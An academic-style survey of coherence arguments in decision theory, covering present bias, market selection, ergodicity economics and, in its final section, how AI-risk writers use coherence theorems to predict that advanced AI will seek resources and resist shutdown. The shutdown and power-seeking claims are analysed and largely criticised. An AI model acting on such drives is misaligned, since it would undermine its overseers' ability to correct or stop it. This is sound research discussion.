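A record of choices can contain no cycle and still violate a further axiom. In an example from Caradonna and Chambers (2025), in *Revealed Invariant Preference*, someone prefers wine today to socks today, socks tomorrow to wine in two days, and socks in two days to wine tomorrow. Stationarity requires that delaying two rewards by the same time never changes their ranking. She would then also have to prefer wine to socks tomorrow and in two days, which creates a cycle:

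wine tomorrow ≻ socks tomorrow ≻ wine in two days ≻ socks in two days ≻ wine tomorrow.

Present bias is the best-documented failure of consistency over time. Exponential discounting gives a reward k days away a weight of δᵏ, where δ is slightly below 1. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting also multiplies the weight of every future reward by β, but leaves today's weight at 1. When β is below 1, the agent is more impatient when choosing between a reward today and a later one than when choosing between two future rewards.

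Suppose that β = 0.7, that δ is so close to 1 that we can ignore it, and that she values money linearly. She owns a claim to $100 on day 10. A dealer makes two offers:

1. Today, day 0, he will replace the claim with $120 on day 11, for $1. Both payments are in the future, so they are worth 0.7 × 100 = $70 and 0.7 × 120 = $84 to her. She pays.
2. On day 10, he will swap the claims back for another $1. The $100 is now immediate and worth $100, while the $120 is still worth only $84. She pays again.

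She ends up with the claim she started with and is $2 poorer.

This works only if she is naive, meaning she doesn't foresee the second trade. A sophisticated agent knows she will swap back. Accepting the first offer would cost her $1 today and leave her with $99 on day 10, which together are worth −1 + 0.7 × 99 = $68.30 to her now. Keeping the original claim is worth $70, so she refuses. She would, however, pay up to $14 today to swap it for the $120 claim if she could not swap back later.

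### Paying not to go to the gym

*Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) studied 7,752 members of three New England health clubs over three years. Members who chose a monthly contract costing more than $70 went 4.3 times a month on average. They paid over $17 a visit, when a ten-visit pass would have cost $10 a visit. About 80% of monthly members would have saved money by paying per visit, and the average loss over a membership was about $600 of the $1,400 paid.

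Club users surveyed by the researchers expected to go 9.5 times a month on average, but actual attendance was 4.17. This gap counts against the explanation that members are sophisticated, although a sophisticated member might choose a flat fee because it makes each visit free and so helps her to go. Monthly members also waited an average of 2.3 full months after their last visit before cancelling. Naive present bias explains both the overestimates and the late cancellations, but so does overconfidence about how easy it will be to fit in exercise. Pressure from sales staff could also explain the high price per visit and the late cancellations. The data therefore support misprediction more firmly than they support any particular discount function.

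### Protection by competition

The dealer in the example has no competitors. Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove that in competitive equilibrium no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what she started with, even if she mispredicts her own future behaviour. They assume her preferences are time-separable, meaning that her enjoyment on one day doesn't depend on what she consumed on another.

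*Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (Laibson, 2018) illustrates the result with a naive consumer who has 3 units of consumption on the first day, 2 on the second and 1 on the third. Her utility each day is the logarithm of her consumption, and β is 1/2.

| | Single trader | Competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After the first trade | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
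| After the second trade | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

A single trader can offer a present-biased person terms she only just accepts each time, and so leave her with less on every day. If traders compete for her business, they have to offer better prices, and she loses nothing by changing her mind.

Competition does not protect a present-biased consumer from every bad result. In another of Laibson's examples, she starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units to consume over three days and trades to 3, 2 and 1. The total is unchanged, so there is no Dutch book, but she is worse off by the preferences she has on each of the three days. She makes these trades even if she is sophisticated, because on the first day she knows she will consume too much on the second.

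Competing lenders can also use the profit from borrowers' later mistakes to attract them. In *Deception and Consumer Protection in Competitive Markets*, Heidhues, Köszegi and Murooka analyse loans with a cheap early-repayment option. Suppose a borrower can repay $100 on day 10 or $142 on day 11. With β = 0.7, the later payment feels like $99.40 on day 10, so she delays. If she had expected β to be 0.71, she would have predicted that it would feel like $100.82 and planned to repay on time. This small error about her own β costs her $42. Lenders may return this money through better initial terms, but she still underestimates the cost of credit and borrows too much.

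### Is this exploitation in the required sense?

The gym member and the naive seller of claims lose money because they are wrong about what they will do. A dealer who plans the two swaps in advance knows something about the agent that she doesn't, and the usual rules for money pumps exclude such an advantage. These losses show that false beliefs about oneself cost money, as false beliefs about the weather do.

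A dealer can avoid this objection by choosing a sophisticated victim. Suppose she already owns the claim to $120 on day 11 and knows that on day 10 he will offer her $100 for it, less a $1 fee. She also knows she would accept. Today she values accepting at 0.7 × 99 = $69.30 and keeping the claim at $84, so she will pay him $10 now not to make the offer, even though she could keep the claim for free by refusing it. This has the same structure as the Upfront Money Pump, and it doesn't require her to be mistaken about the facts or about herself.

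But unlike the candidate with cyclic preferences, this agent changes her ranking of the two claims between day 0 and day 10. On either day, her preferences can satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Like Ulysses, she pays to restrain a later self, and to fault her for this, we need a reason why her preferences on different days should agree. Briggs's reply to Christensen's comparison with a married couple suggests that they should agree because a person has to make plans. That reason rests on the value of planning, not on the dealer's $10.

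## Wealth in the long run: market selection and ergodicity economics

A dealer can exploit an agent only if he knows which trades she will accept. Even without such a dealer, people who bet badly might lose wealth in markets to people who bet well. Economists have worked out when this happens and which traits it favors. Separately, the physicist Ole Peters and his collaborators argue that people should judge gambles by how fast their wealth would grow over time, and that expected utility theory neglects this.

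### The old conjecture

In the 1950s, several economists appealed to natural selection to defend the assumption that firms maximize profits. Milton Friedman argued that firms that happen to behave this way will prosper and the rest will lose resources, however their managers make decisions. Armen Alchian, who was more cautious, pointed out that a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) quotes his comparison to a race, where the award goes to the fastest "even if all the competitors loaf". Paul Cootner applied the idea to investors in 1964. He thought that better forecasters would accumulate wealth and so bring prices closer to their true values.

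### A market that updates like a Bayesian

Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, test the conjecture on a simple betting market. In each round, traders buy heads tickets, which pay $1 if a coin lands heads, and tails tickets, which pay $1 if it lands tails. They all have logarithmic utility and save the same fraction of their wealth. Each trader therefore does best by dividing her savings between the two tickets in proportion to her credences. The price of a heads ticket is then the traders' average credence in heads, weighted by wealth.

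Suppose the coin is fair, Ruth's credence in heads is 0.5, and Dan's is 0.6. Each has $100 to invest, and we ignore their consumption. Ruth spends $50 on heads and Dan spends $60, so a heads ticket costs 55 cents. If the coin lands heads, Ruth ends the round with $90.91 and Dan with $109.09. If it lands tails, Ruth has $111.11 and Dan has $88.89.

These changes match Bayesian updating. If an observer initially thinks the coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.6, then after seeing heads her credence in 0.6 is 0.30/0.55, or about 0.545, which is also Dan's new share of the wealth. The new price of a heads ticket equals her new credence that the next toss will land heads.

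One heads and one tails together multiply the ratio of Ruth's wealth to Dan's by

(0.5/0.6) × (0.5/0.4) = 25/24,

so Ruth gains about 2% a round on Dan. After 250 heads and 250 tails, her wealth has grown by a factor of about 27,000 relative to his. Luck could still put Dan ahead after 500 rounds, but this would take at least 276 heads, which has a probability of about 1%.

In general, a trader's long-run disadvantage depends on the relative entropy of her bets. If the true chances are q₁, q₂ and so on, and she puts fractions b₁, b₂ and so on of her investment on the corresponding results, it is

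q₁ log(q₁/b₁) + q₂ log(q₂/b₂) + …

The relative entropy is 0 for Ruth and about 0.0204 for Dan. If nobody's credences are correct, the trader with the lowest relative entropy ends up with almost all the wealth, and prices stay wrong. For example, if one trader has a credence of 0.6 and the other 0.7, the price of a heads ticket approaches 60 cents.

### What survival requires

*Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni 2000) and *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley 2006) prove much more general results, which don't require logarithmic utility. If some traders have correct beliefs, anyone whose beliefs stay wrong eventually loses everything, provided that markets are complete (traders can bet on every possible state), total wealth is bounded, and the traders are equally patient.

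To see why, suppose that Ruth and Dan can buy consumption for every possible sequence of tosses. Each of them buys it until its marginal utility, weighted by its probability and discounted for delay, is proportional to its price. They face the same prices, so after any sequence of t tosses,

Dan's marginal utility / Ruth's marginal utility = k × (Ruth's discount factor / Dan's)ᵗ × (Ruth's probability for the sequence / Dan's),

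where k is a constant. If they are equally patient, the right-hand side almost surely grows without limit, because Ruth's probabilities are correct. Ruth's marginal utility can't fall to zero, since total consumption is bounded. So Dan's must grow without limit, which happens only if his consumption shrinks to nothing.

A more patient trader can outlast one with more accurate beliefs. A trader's survival index is the logarithm of her discount factor minus her relative entropy, and traders without the highest index vanish. If Ruth's discount factor is 0.95 and Dan's is 0.98, her index is about −0.051 and his is about −0.041. Ruth vanishes despite her more accurate beliefs because Dan saves more.

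Selection therefore favours accurate beliefs and saving, not obedience to the axioms themselves. Dan can satisfy all of Savage's postulates and still lose everything. A third trader who puts half her money on each side because that is easiest does as well as Ruth, even if she has no credences.

Some traders who violate the postulates also survive. Blume and Easley describe Scott Condie's result on traders who use maximin with a set of probability functions. If the economy as a whole faces no risk, these traders can survive alongside expected-utility maximizers with correct beliefs, but they don't affect prices in the long run. If the economy does face risk and the true probabilities lie inside their set, they vanish.

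Conditionalization doesn't guarantee survival either. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos 2025) compares Bayesians with "no-regret" learners, who have no prior and adjust their investments in response to results. An investor's regret is how far the logarithm of her wealth falls short of the logarithm of what she would have had with the best fixed division of her money. She does not survive if her regret exceeds a competitor's by an amount that grows without limit.

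A Bayesian who considers finitely many hypotheses drives no-regret learners out of the market if one of those hypotheses is true. If even the closest is slightly wrong, they drive her out instead. For example, a Bayesian who thinks a fair coin's chance of heads must be 0.55 or 0.7 will become certain of 0.55. Her wealth will then keep shrinking by about 0.5% a round relative to that of someone with correct beliefs, whereas a no-regret learner's average loss per round falls towards zero. Easley and colleagues therefore propose a hybrid that starts as a Bayesian and switches to a no-regret method if its results lag too far behind.

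### Where selection fails

When markets are incomplete, an overly optimistic trader can end up with nearly all the wealth. In Blume and Easley's example, one trader correctly believes that an asset will double her money each period, while another wrongly believes that it will triple his. He saves more because of this mistake, and no available asset lets her bet against him. They start with equal wealth, but after ten periods her share is below 2%. In a similar economy with complete markets, his share would shrink toward zero instead.

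If total wealth grows fast enough, a trader with less accurate beliefs can end up with almost all of it if her marginal utility falls more slowly as she gets richer, because she is more willing to postpone consumption. Even the firms that Friedman had in mind may fail. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner showed in 1999 that a firm that maximizes the expected discounted value of its dividends pays out so much that a run of losses almost surely bankrupts it eventually.

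Whether traders survive in a market does not determine whether they affect prices. In *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders*, Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2006) show that irrational traders can affect prices significantly even when their wealth becomes negligible, and mention related work in which such traders survive without affecting prices. Kogan, Ross and colleagues later explained that traders' influence on prices depends on how much their shares of consumption fluctuate, not on how large those shares are.

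Economists still dispute how long bad traders last. In the model in *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026), this depends on how the types of trader affect one another and on differences in the frictions they face. The model uses replicator dynamics, in which more successful strategies spread through a population. Blume and Easley had complained that economists often choose this rule because it is traditional in game theory, without evidence that traders imitate one another like this.

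An older dispute concerns noise traders, who mistake meaningless signals for information. In 1991 Bradford DeLong and colleagues argued that noise traders could survive as a group, because a lucky few would get rich enough to make up for the rest. Blume and Easley reply that this argument takes the number of traders to infinity before it takes time to infinity. With any fixed number of traders, each noise trader's share of the wealth, and therefore the group's, eventually shrinks to nothing.

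### A gamble that grows on average

The order of these two limits is also central to ergodicity economics. Suppose a fair coin adds 50% to a player's wealth on heads and takes 40% on tails. After two rounds, $100 has become $225, $90, $90 or $36, with equal probability. The average is $110.25, which is growth of 5% a round, but three of the four results are losses. Over many rounds, heads and tails come up about equally often, so a typical player's wealth shrinks by about 5% a round (√(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95). After 100 rounds she has only about a 14% chance of being ahead.

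A quantity is ergodic if its average over all possible results equals its average over time for a single individual. Growth in wealth isn't ergodic in this gamble. In *The ergodicity problem in economics*, Peters argues that economists wrongly assume ergodicity throughout their theories. He proposes instead that people maximize the growth rate of their wealth over time. A gamble is worth taking under the rule in his *Menger 1934 revisited* (2011) if this rate is positive, so the player should refuse this one.

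The proposal agrees with John Kelly's 1956 rule for repeated betting, which is to stake the fraction of one's wealth that maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth. In this gamble that fraction is a quarter, so each bet either raises wealth by 12.5% or lowers it by 10%.

| Starting with $100 | Stake everything | Stake a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth per round | 5% | 1.25% |
| Typical growth per round | −5.1% | 0.6% |
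| Average wealth after 100 rounds | $13,150 | $346 |
| Median wealth after 100 rounds | $0.52 | $186 |

Ruth follows Kelly's rule in the betting market because she divides her money according to the true chances. As Sandroni notes, Blume and Easley showed in 1992 that if all traders save in the same way, those who maximize the expected logarithm of the next period's outcomes end up with all the wealth.

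A growth maximizer should value money logarithmically only when gains and losses multiply wealth. If each round instead adds or subtracts a fixed sum, the growth rate is the average change per round, so a growth maximizer should value money linearly. According to *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018), these logarithmic and linear transformations of wealth let us write growth over time as an expected value. Peters and his collaborators therefore predict that people's attitudes to risk will change with their circumstances.

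### The Copenhagen experiments

*Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (Meder, Rabe et al., 2021) tested this prediction on 18 people in Copenhagen. On each of two days, participants started with 1,000 kroner (about $155) and learned how nine images changed their wealth. On one day each image added or subtracted a fixed sum, and on the other it multiplied their wealth by a fixed factor. They then made 312 choices between pairs of gambles, each a coin toss between two images. They didn't see the results. At the end of the day, the experimenters picked ten results at random and applied them to the participants' wealth. Participants were more averse to risk on the multiplicative day.

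The experiment drew criticism because participants had to guess their current wealth and because the two days differed in other ways. *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk* (Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered replication with 58 participants, who could see their wealth change after every choice. On a scale where 0 means linear utility and 1 means logarithmic utility, the group estimates of risk aversion were 0.10 in the additive session and 1.06 in the multiplicative one. All 58 participants shifted in the predicted direction. Personality still mattered, since people who were more cautious than others in one session tended to be more cautious in the other. *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, 2022), a Brussels study, found a similar shift only when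 participants decided under time pressure.

This is good evidence that people adapt to the kind of gamble they face, but weaker evidence against expected utility theory. Skjold and colleagues test a specific version of the theory, in which each person applies one fixed utility function to her wealth after each round. In *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* (2020), Doctor, Wakker and Wang object to this treatment of the first experiment because participants could spend only their final payout. They also suggest that multiplicative gambles are harder to assess, which could make people more cautious.

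The point about payouts applies to the replication too, since it paid people in proportion to their final wealth. Suppose a player has logarithmic utility for her final total and now holds 1,000 points. If this were the last round, she would refuse a coin toss that adds 400 points or takes away 300, because 1,400 × 700 is less than 1,000². But if she is sure to gain 9,000 more points in later additive rounds, she will accept, because 10,400 × 9,700 is more than 10,000². In a multiplicative game, later rounds multiply both possible results by the same factors, so they don't affect her choice. The same utility function would therefore look nearly linear in the additive session and logarithmic in the multiplicative one.

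### Growth and expected utility

Paul Samuelson objected to Kelly's rule long before Peters's work, including in a 1979 paper. He accepted that someone who follows the rule will almost surely end up richer than someone who always stakes a different fraction, if they play long enough. But he denied that everyone should therefore follow it. A player who values money linearly prefers to stake everything, because a few enormous wins raise the average to $13,150. A player whose utility is −1 divided by her wealth stakes only about an eighth of it each round, however many rounds there are, because she cares more about bad runs. Few people value money linearly over such a range, so most already have a reason within expected utility theory to refuse Peters's gamble.

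Doctor and colleagues add that expected utility theory applies to a single choice and needs no assumption about averages over time. They also give a counterexample to the goal of maximizing expected growth. Someone with $10,000 chooses between two processes, each lasting three rounds. The first divides her wealth by 1,000 every round, which leaves her with less than a cent. The second multiplies her wealth by 10 in each round with probability 0.9999 and otherwise divides it by 10 to the power 200,000. The second gives her a better than 99.9% chance of ending up with $10 million, but the first has the higher expected growth rate.

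Peters could correctly reply that three rounds are not a long run, and that the second process would almost surely ruin anyone who stayed in it long enough. But then growth over time is a poor guide to short series of choices. An expected-utility maximizer with logarithmic utility would also choose the first process, because her utility has no lower limit. The example therefore counts against using logarithmic utility for extreme losses, whatever the theoretical reason for using it.

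In repeated gambles where only wealth matters and gains compound, maximizing growth is the same as maximizing expected utility with a logarithmic utility function, so it satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. The axioms don't specify the utility function, so Peters's proposal adds a claim about which one to use. That claim suits an investor who reinvests everything better than it suits most people. Doctor and colleagues point out that people care about what they consume along the way, and that growth rates are undefined for outcomes that aren't quantities.

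The match is less complete when the timing of payments is uncertain. *Risk Preferences in Time Lotteries* (2021) reports that no utility function of wealth then makes the expected value equal the average over time. Maximizing growth can also conflict with independence in such cases. Suppose a worker will repeat one task forever and wants the highest average daily pay. Task A takes one day and pays $100, while task B takes 11 days and pays $1,000, or about $91 a day, so she prefers A. Now suppose that before each task, a coin toss decides whether she does it or wastes ten days for nothing. With A she earns an average of $50 every 5.5 days, or about $9 a day. With B she earns an average of $500 every 10.5 days, or about $48 a day, so she now prefers B.

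This violates independence if the options are single tasks. But the worker is choosing a policy to follow forever, and each policy almost surely gives her a known rate of pay. An expected-utility maximizer can rank those rates in the same order. Independence would then apply to a single toss that decided which policy she followed permanently, and she could still prefer A in that case.

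## How arguments about AI risk use these results

Since 2007, writers on the risks of advanced AI have used coherence results to predict how such systems will behave. The usual argument runs as follows:

1. An agent that does not act as if maximizing expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So they will act as if maximizing expected utility.
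4. Agents that do so will usually want to gain resources, avoid being shut down and keep their goals from changing, whatever those goals are.

The coherence argument is only one part of the case for AI risk. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts lists it alongside two other reasons to expect goal-directed systems: such systems are economically valuable, and training may produce them unintentionally.

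The AI risk argument also differs from Gustafsson's in its conclusion, which is a prediction that AI systems will satisfy the axioms. He argues that rationality requires agents to satisfy them. Someone could accept all of his money-pump arguments and still doubt the prediction.

### From Omohundro to Yudkowsky

In an early version of the argument, *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that systems that improve themselves converge on a design based on von Neumann's economics and acquire drives towards efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. *The basic AI drives* (2008) defines a drive as a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it. By 2011, in the slides *Design principles for safe AGI*, Omohundro listed "Rational systems will resist shutdown" as a theorem.

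Omohundro tried to derive expected utility from the absence of "vulnerabilities", meaning ways to lose resources without benefit. Thornley finds two mistakes in the derivation. First, Omohundro assumes that an agent without cyclic preferences must have a complete ranking, but someone with a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album has no complete ranking, even though their preferences aren't cyclic. Second, for lotteries, Omohundro relies on a simplified version of Green's argument, but Green assumed completeness, transitivity and continuity from the start.

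The best-known version is Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), written for the online encyclopedia Arbital. In one example, a hospital administrator wants only to save as many lives as possible with a fixed budget. If he pays $1 million to save one life while refusing to save another for $500,000, he could save more lives with the same money. His choices must therefore fit some consistent price for a life, even though he doesn't care about money. If he cares about both children and pensioners, his choices must also fit some rate of exchange between them. Otherwise he could save more of one group without saving fewer of the other.

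This resembles the separating line in Wald's theorem, and it works only if the options are small enough to combine freely. Suppose Robert can fund only one of three programmes, which would save ten children, ten pensioners, or four of each. Neither of the first two dominates the third, but at any fixed rate of exchange between children and pensioners, at least one of them is worth more than the third. Yudkowsky acknowledges that large, indivisible options create exceptions.

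The essay also describes a money pump against Allais's choices, in which someone pays a penny to switch gambles before a coin toss and another penny to switch back after it. An agent with foresight would refuse to pay the first penny, so the pump needs Gustafsson's later improvements to work against such an agent.

In a footnote, Yudkowsky describes these examples as "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist", not as proofs, and he names Wald's complete class theorem as the real argument for expected utility. His case rests on the number of results that support the same conclusion, which he compares to "multiple spotlights all shining on the same core mathematical structure". He concludes that expected utility is the best interim guess about how an advanced machine would look to us, if we could not see it going in circles.

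### What the cited theorems prove

| Result | Main assumptions | Conclusion | About loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Complete, transitive, independent and continuous preferences over lotteries | The agent ranks lotteries by expected utility | No |
| Savage | Seven postulates about acts, including completeness | The agent ranks acts by expected utility, using her own probabilities | No |
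| Jeffrey–Bolker | Complete, transitive and continuous preferences among propositions, plus averaging and impartiality | Desirabilities are probability-weighted averages | No |
| Cox | A single number for each belief, and fixed rules connecting the numbers | Some rescaling of the numbers obeys the laws of probability | No |
| Dutch book theorems | One fair price for each bet | A finite set of bets guarantees a loss exactly when the prices break the probability axioms | Yes |
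| Lewis's Dutch book | Coherent credences, and a known plan for updating on evidence that does not overlap | Planning to depart from conditionalization allows a sure loss | Yes |
| Green | Complete, transitive and continuous preferences that respect stochastic dominance | Violating independence allows a losing series of swaps | Yes |
| Complete class theorem | Numerical losses, averaged within each state | With finitely many states, every admissible rule minimizes expected loss for some prior | Yes |

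Loss does not appear in any of the theorems that derive expected utility from preferences. The theorems in which it does appear either concern only beliefs or assume much of expected utility theory.

### Are there any coherence theorems?

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley concludes that no theorem supports the argument's opening premise. That premise requires a proof that any agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it acts as if maximizing expected utility, and none of the cited results proves this.

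Some critics replied that this definition of a coherence theorem is too narrow. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* applies the term to results showing that beliefs or decisions with certain properties fit a mathematical structure, including Cox's theorem and the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem. Thornley answers that people may use the term however they like, but that a theorem that doesn't link loss to expected utility can't support the premise.

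Other critics said that informal summaries of theorems always leave out some assumptions. One of them offered a small theorem of the kind said to be missing. Suppose an agent has a definite amount it would pay to move from any situation to any other, which is negative if it must be paid to move. Suppose also that no cycle of moves costs it money overall. If it would pay to move from A to B and from B to C, it must demand payment to move from C back to A, because otherwise the three moves together would cost it money.

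This theorem is valid, but it rules out only cycles. It also assumes that the agent can put a price on every move, which is a form of completeness. Both sides agree on this and now disagree only about how seriously the earlier summaries misled people.

The argument that many theorems point to the same conclusion has a related weakness. Every result in the table assumes that the agent has a complete ranking, a single number for each belief, or a numerical loss for each outcome. Agreement among the theorems doesn't support these assumptions, however many there are. Gustafsson's money pump could support completeness separately, but an agent can avoid it by following Thornley's policy of remembering rejected options.

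Completeness matters to the problem of designing a useful AI system that lets people shut it down. According to Benavoli and colleagues, Thornley proved that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference about whether its shutdown button is pressed, and will try to bring about what it prefers. That result applies to agents with complete preferences, and Thornley hopes that designers can avoid the problem by giving agents preferential gaps. This approach would not work if coherence theorems ruled out such gaps in advanced systems.

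### A theorem about final states

John Wentworth and David Lorell responded to common criticisms of coherence arguments with a theorem of their own in *A simple toy coherence theorem* (2024). It assumes that:

- each action has a single, certain result;
- the agent knows the current state and chooses by that state and the time;
- only the state at a fixed final time has any value.

Suppose a robot can move from any of three rooms to any other each minute, and only the room it ends up in matters. A policy of always staying put can be the best one from every starting point only if all the rooms are equally good. A robot in the kitchen could move to the study, so the kitchen must be at least as good as the study, and the same reasoning applies to every pair of rooms in either direction.

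More generally, a policy makes inconsistent choices if, at the same time, it would pick A over B from one state and B over A from another. Such a policy can be optimal only if the final states that A and B lead to are equally good. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if chains of these inconsistencies connect all the final states, the policy is optimal only when *all* final states are equally good, and that otherwise it can be optimal even when some are better than others. The theorem involves no trades or opponents, and they say it extends easily to approximately optimal policies.

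The theorem does link failing to maximize with getting a worse outcome. But it does not involve probabilities, so it cannot show that an agent must maximize *expected* utility. Wentworth and Lorell say that uncertainty about the current state breaks the proof. The theorem also gives every final state a numerical value. A robot with preferential gaps between all three rooms could stay where it is and never end up in a room it likes less than another it could have reached.

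### What the utilities are about

Knowing only that an AI system maximizes expected utility tells us little about its behaviour, because any behaviour maximizes some utility function over complete histories. Rohin Shah argued this in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, and AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) makes the same point. Even a robot that only twitches could be maximizing such a function. Grace (2021) gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. If she wanted a trip to Paris, the airline has not pumped her for money.

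Wentworth and Lorell reply that coherence concerns utility over something specific. With the right charges, any electric field is possible, but far fewer fields are possible in empty space. Similarly, if an agent cares only about a distant final state, most of what it does along the way has to serve that state. They agree that their theorem would not constrain the agent's behavior if the agent could also value each step for its own sake. In the comments on *A simple toy coherence theorem*, a reader asked why we should expect a superintelligence to care only about such states. The theorem doesn't answer this, because it assumes what the agent cares about.

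The step from utility functions to dangerous goals also depends on how outcomes are described. The thesis of instrumental convergence, as Gallow sums it up in *Instrumental Convergence?*, is that a wide range of ends have common means, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. Suppose a robot can shut down now, or stay on and then go left or right. If it cares only about which of the three final states results, and every ranking of them is equally likely, staying on is best with probability 2/3. But suppose it cares about the whole history of its commands, and its program would still issue an ineffective "left" or "right" after shutdown. Then it shuts down in two of the possible histories and stays on in the other two, so if every ranking of the four is equally likely, staying on is best with probability 1/2.

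Both robots satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so the case for self-preservation comes from assumptions about what the robot values and how likely different values are. A robot that most prefers to end up switched off is also coherent, so Omohundro's "theorem" about shutdown needs a premise about goals. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the leading defences of instrumental convergence do not establish a version strong enough to show that power-seeking AI would disempower humanity.

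### Does incoherence create pressure to change?

In her post *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace accepts that coherence is compatible with any behaviour, but defends the claim in the title. The force acts only on systems that already have goals that their choices might thwart. For example, a system whose goal is to have fruit, and which keeps losing it through inconsistent trades, has a reason to change how it trades.

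This claim is more plausible than the claim that advanced systems must be coherent, but also weaker. It leaves open how strong the pressure is and where it leads. Someone with cyclic preferences among three pizza toppings, for instance, could end the cycle by adopting any of the six strict rankings. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace herself later questioned whether the kind of goal-directedness that coherence favours would make a system try to control the universe.

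Preferential gaps may attract less pressure than cycles do. Suppose a system has a gap between A and B, picks A with probability p, and cannot foresee later offers. Half the time, picking B would have led to an offer of A+, so picking A gets a dominated result. The other half of the time, picking A would have led to an offer of B+, so picking B does. Its chance of a dominated result is

0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5,

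whatever p is, so a designer could not reduce it by giving the system a fixed preference. If the first situation came up 60% of the time, always picking B would reduce the chance to 0.4. A designer therefore has this reason to fill the gap only if some offers are more common than others, and a system with foresight could avoid the dominated results without filling it. On the other hand, such a system may have no reason to protect its gaps either, since acquiring a preference for A over B would not lead it to choose anything it now considers worse than B. That is a difficulty for anyone who wants to rely on gaps to keep it open to shutdown.

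The premise that advanced systems will avoid exploitation is also open to question. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) examines the argument that such systems must therefore act as if maximizing expected utility. He concludes that the argument fails, but that we can learn something about how to model these systems from the way it fails.

One problem is that avoiding every possible exploitation may not be worth the cost. Suppose a trading system has a cycle in its preferences that someone exploits once in 10,000 trades, costing it $60 each time. The expected loss is 0.6 cents a trade. If checking for cycles costs 1 cent a trade, the system loses less by not checking. It could also refuse to deal with anyone who offered a suspicious series of trades. Unlike Gustafsson's argument, a prediction about real systems depends on which situations they will face and how much it costs to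 prepare for them.

*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), which invites mathematicians to work on the subject, separates the theorem from the prediction about real agents. Levine calls von Neumann and Morgenstern's result the classical coherence theorem and correctly states it as a claim about any preferences that satisfy the four axioms. Levine then gives two reasons why real agents might fit it. The first is that an agent with intransitive preferences will pay to trade around a cycle, so competition may select for agents that are well modelled as maximizing something. The second is that reinforcement learning trains agents with a numerical reward, though a footnote warns that trained agents often do not adopt that reward as their own goal.

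Levine's version is more careful than the one Thornley criticizes, because it presents selection as a tendency rather than as part of the theorem. But selection against cyclic preferences covers only part of one axiom, and market evidence suggests that selection rewards accurate beliefs and saving more than it rewards obeying the axioms. Levine also defines utility over whole trajectories, which include every action the agent takes. Shah's objection applies most directly to such utilities, since a trajectory can be valuable just because it contains those actions.
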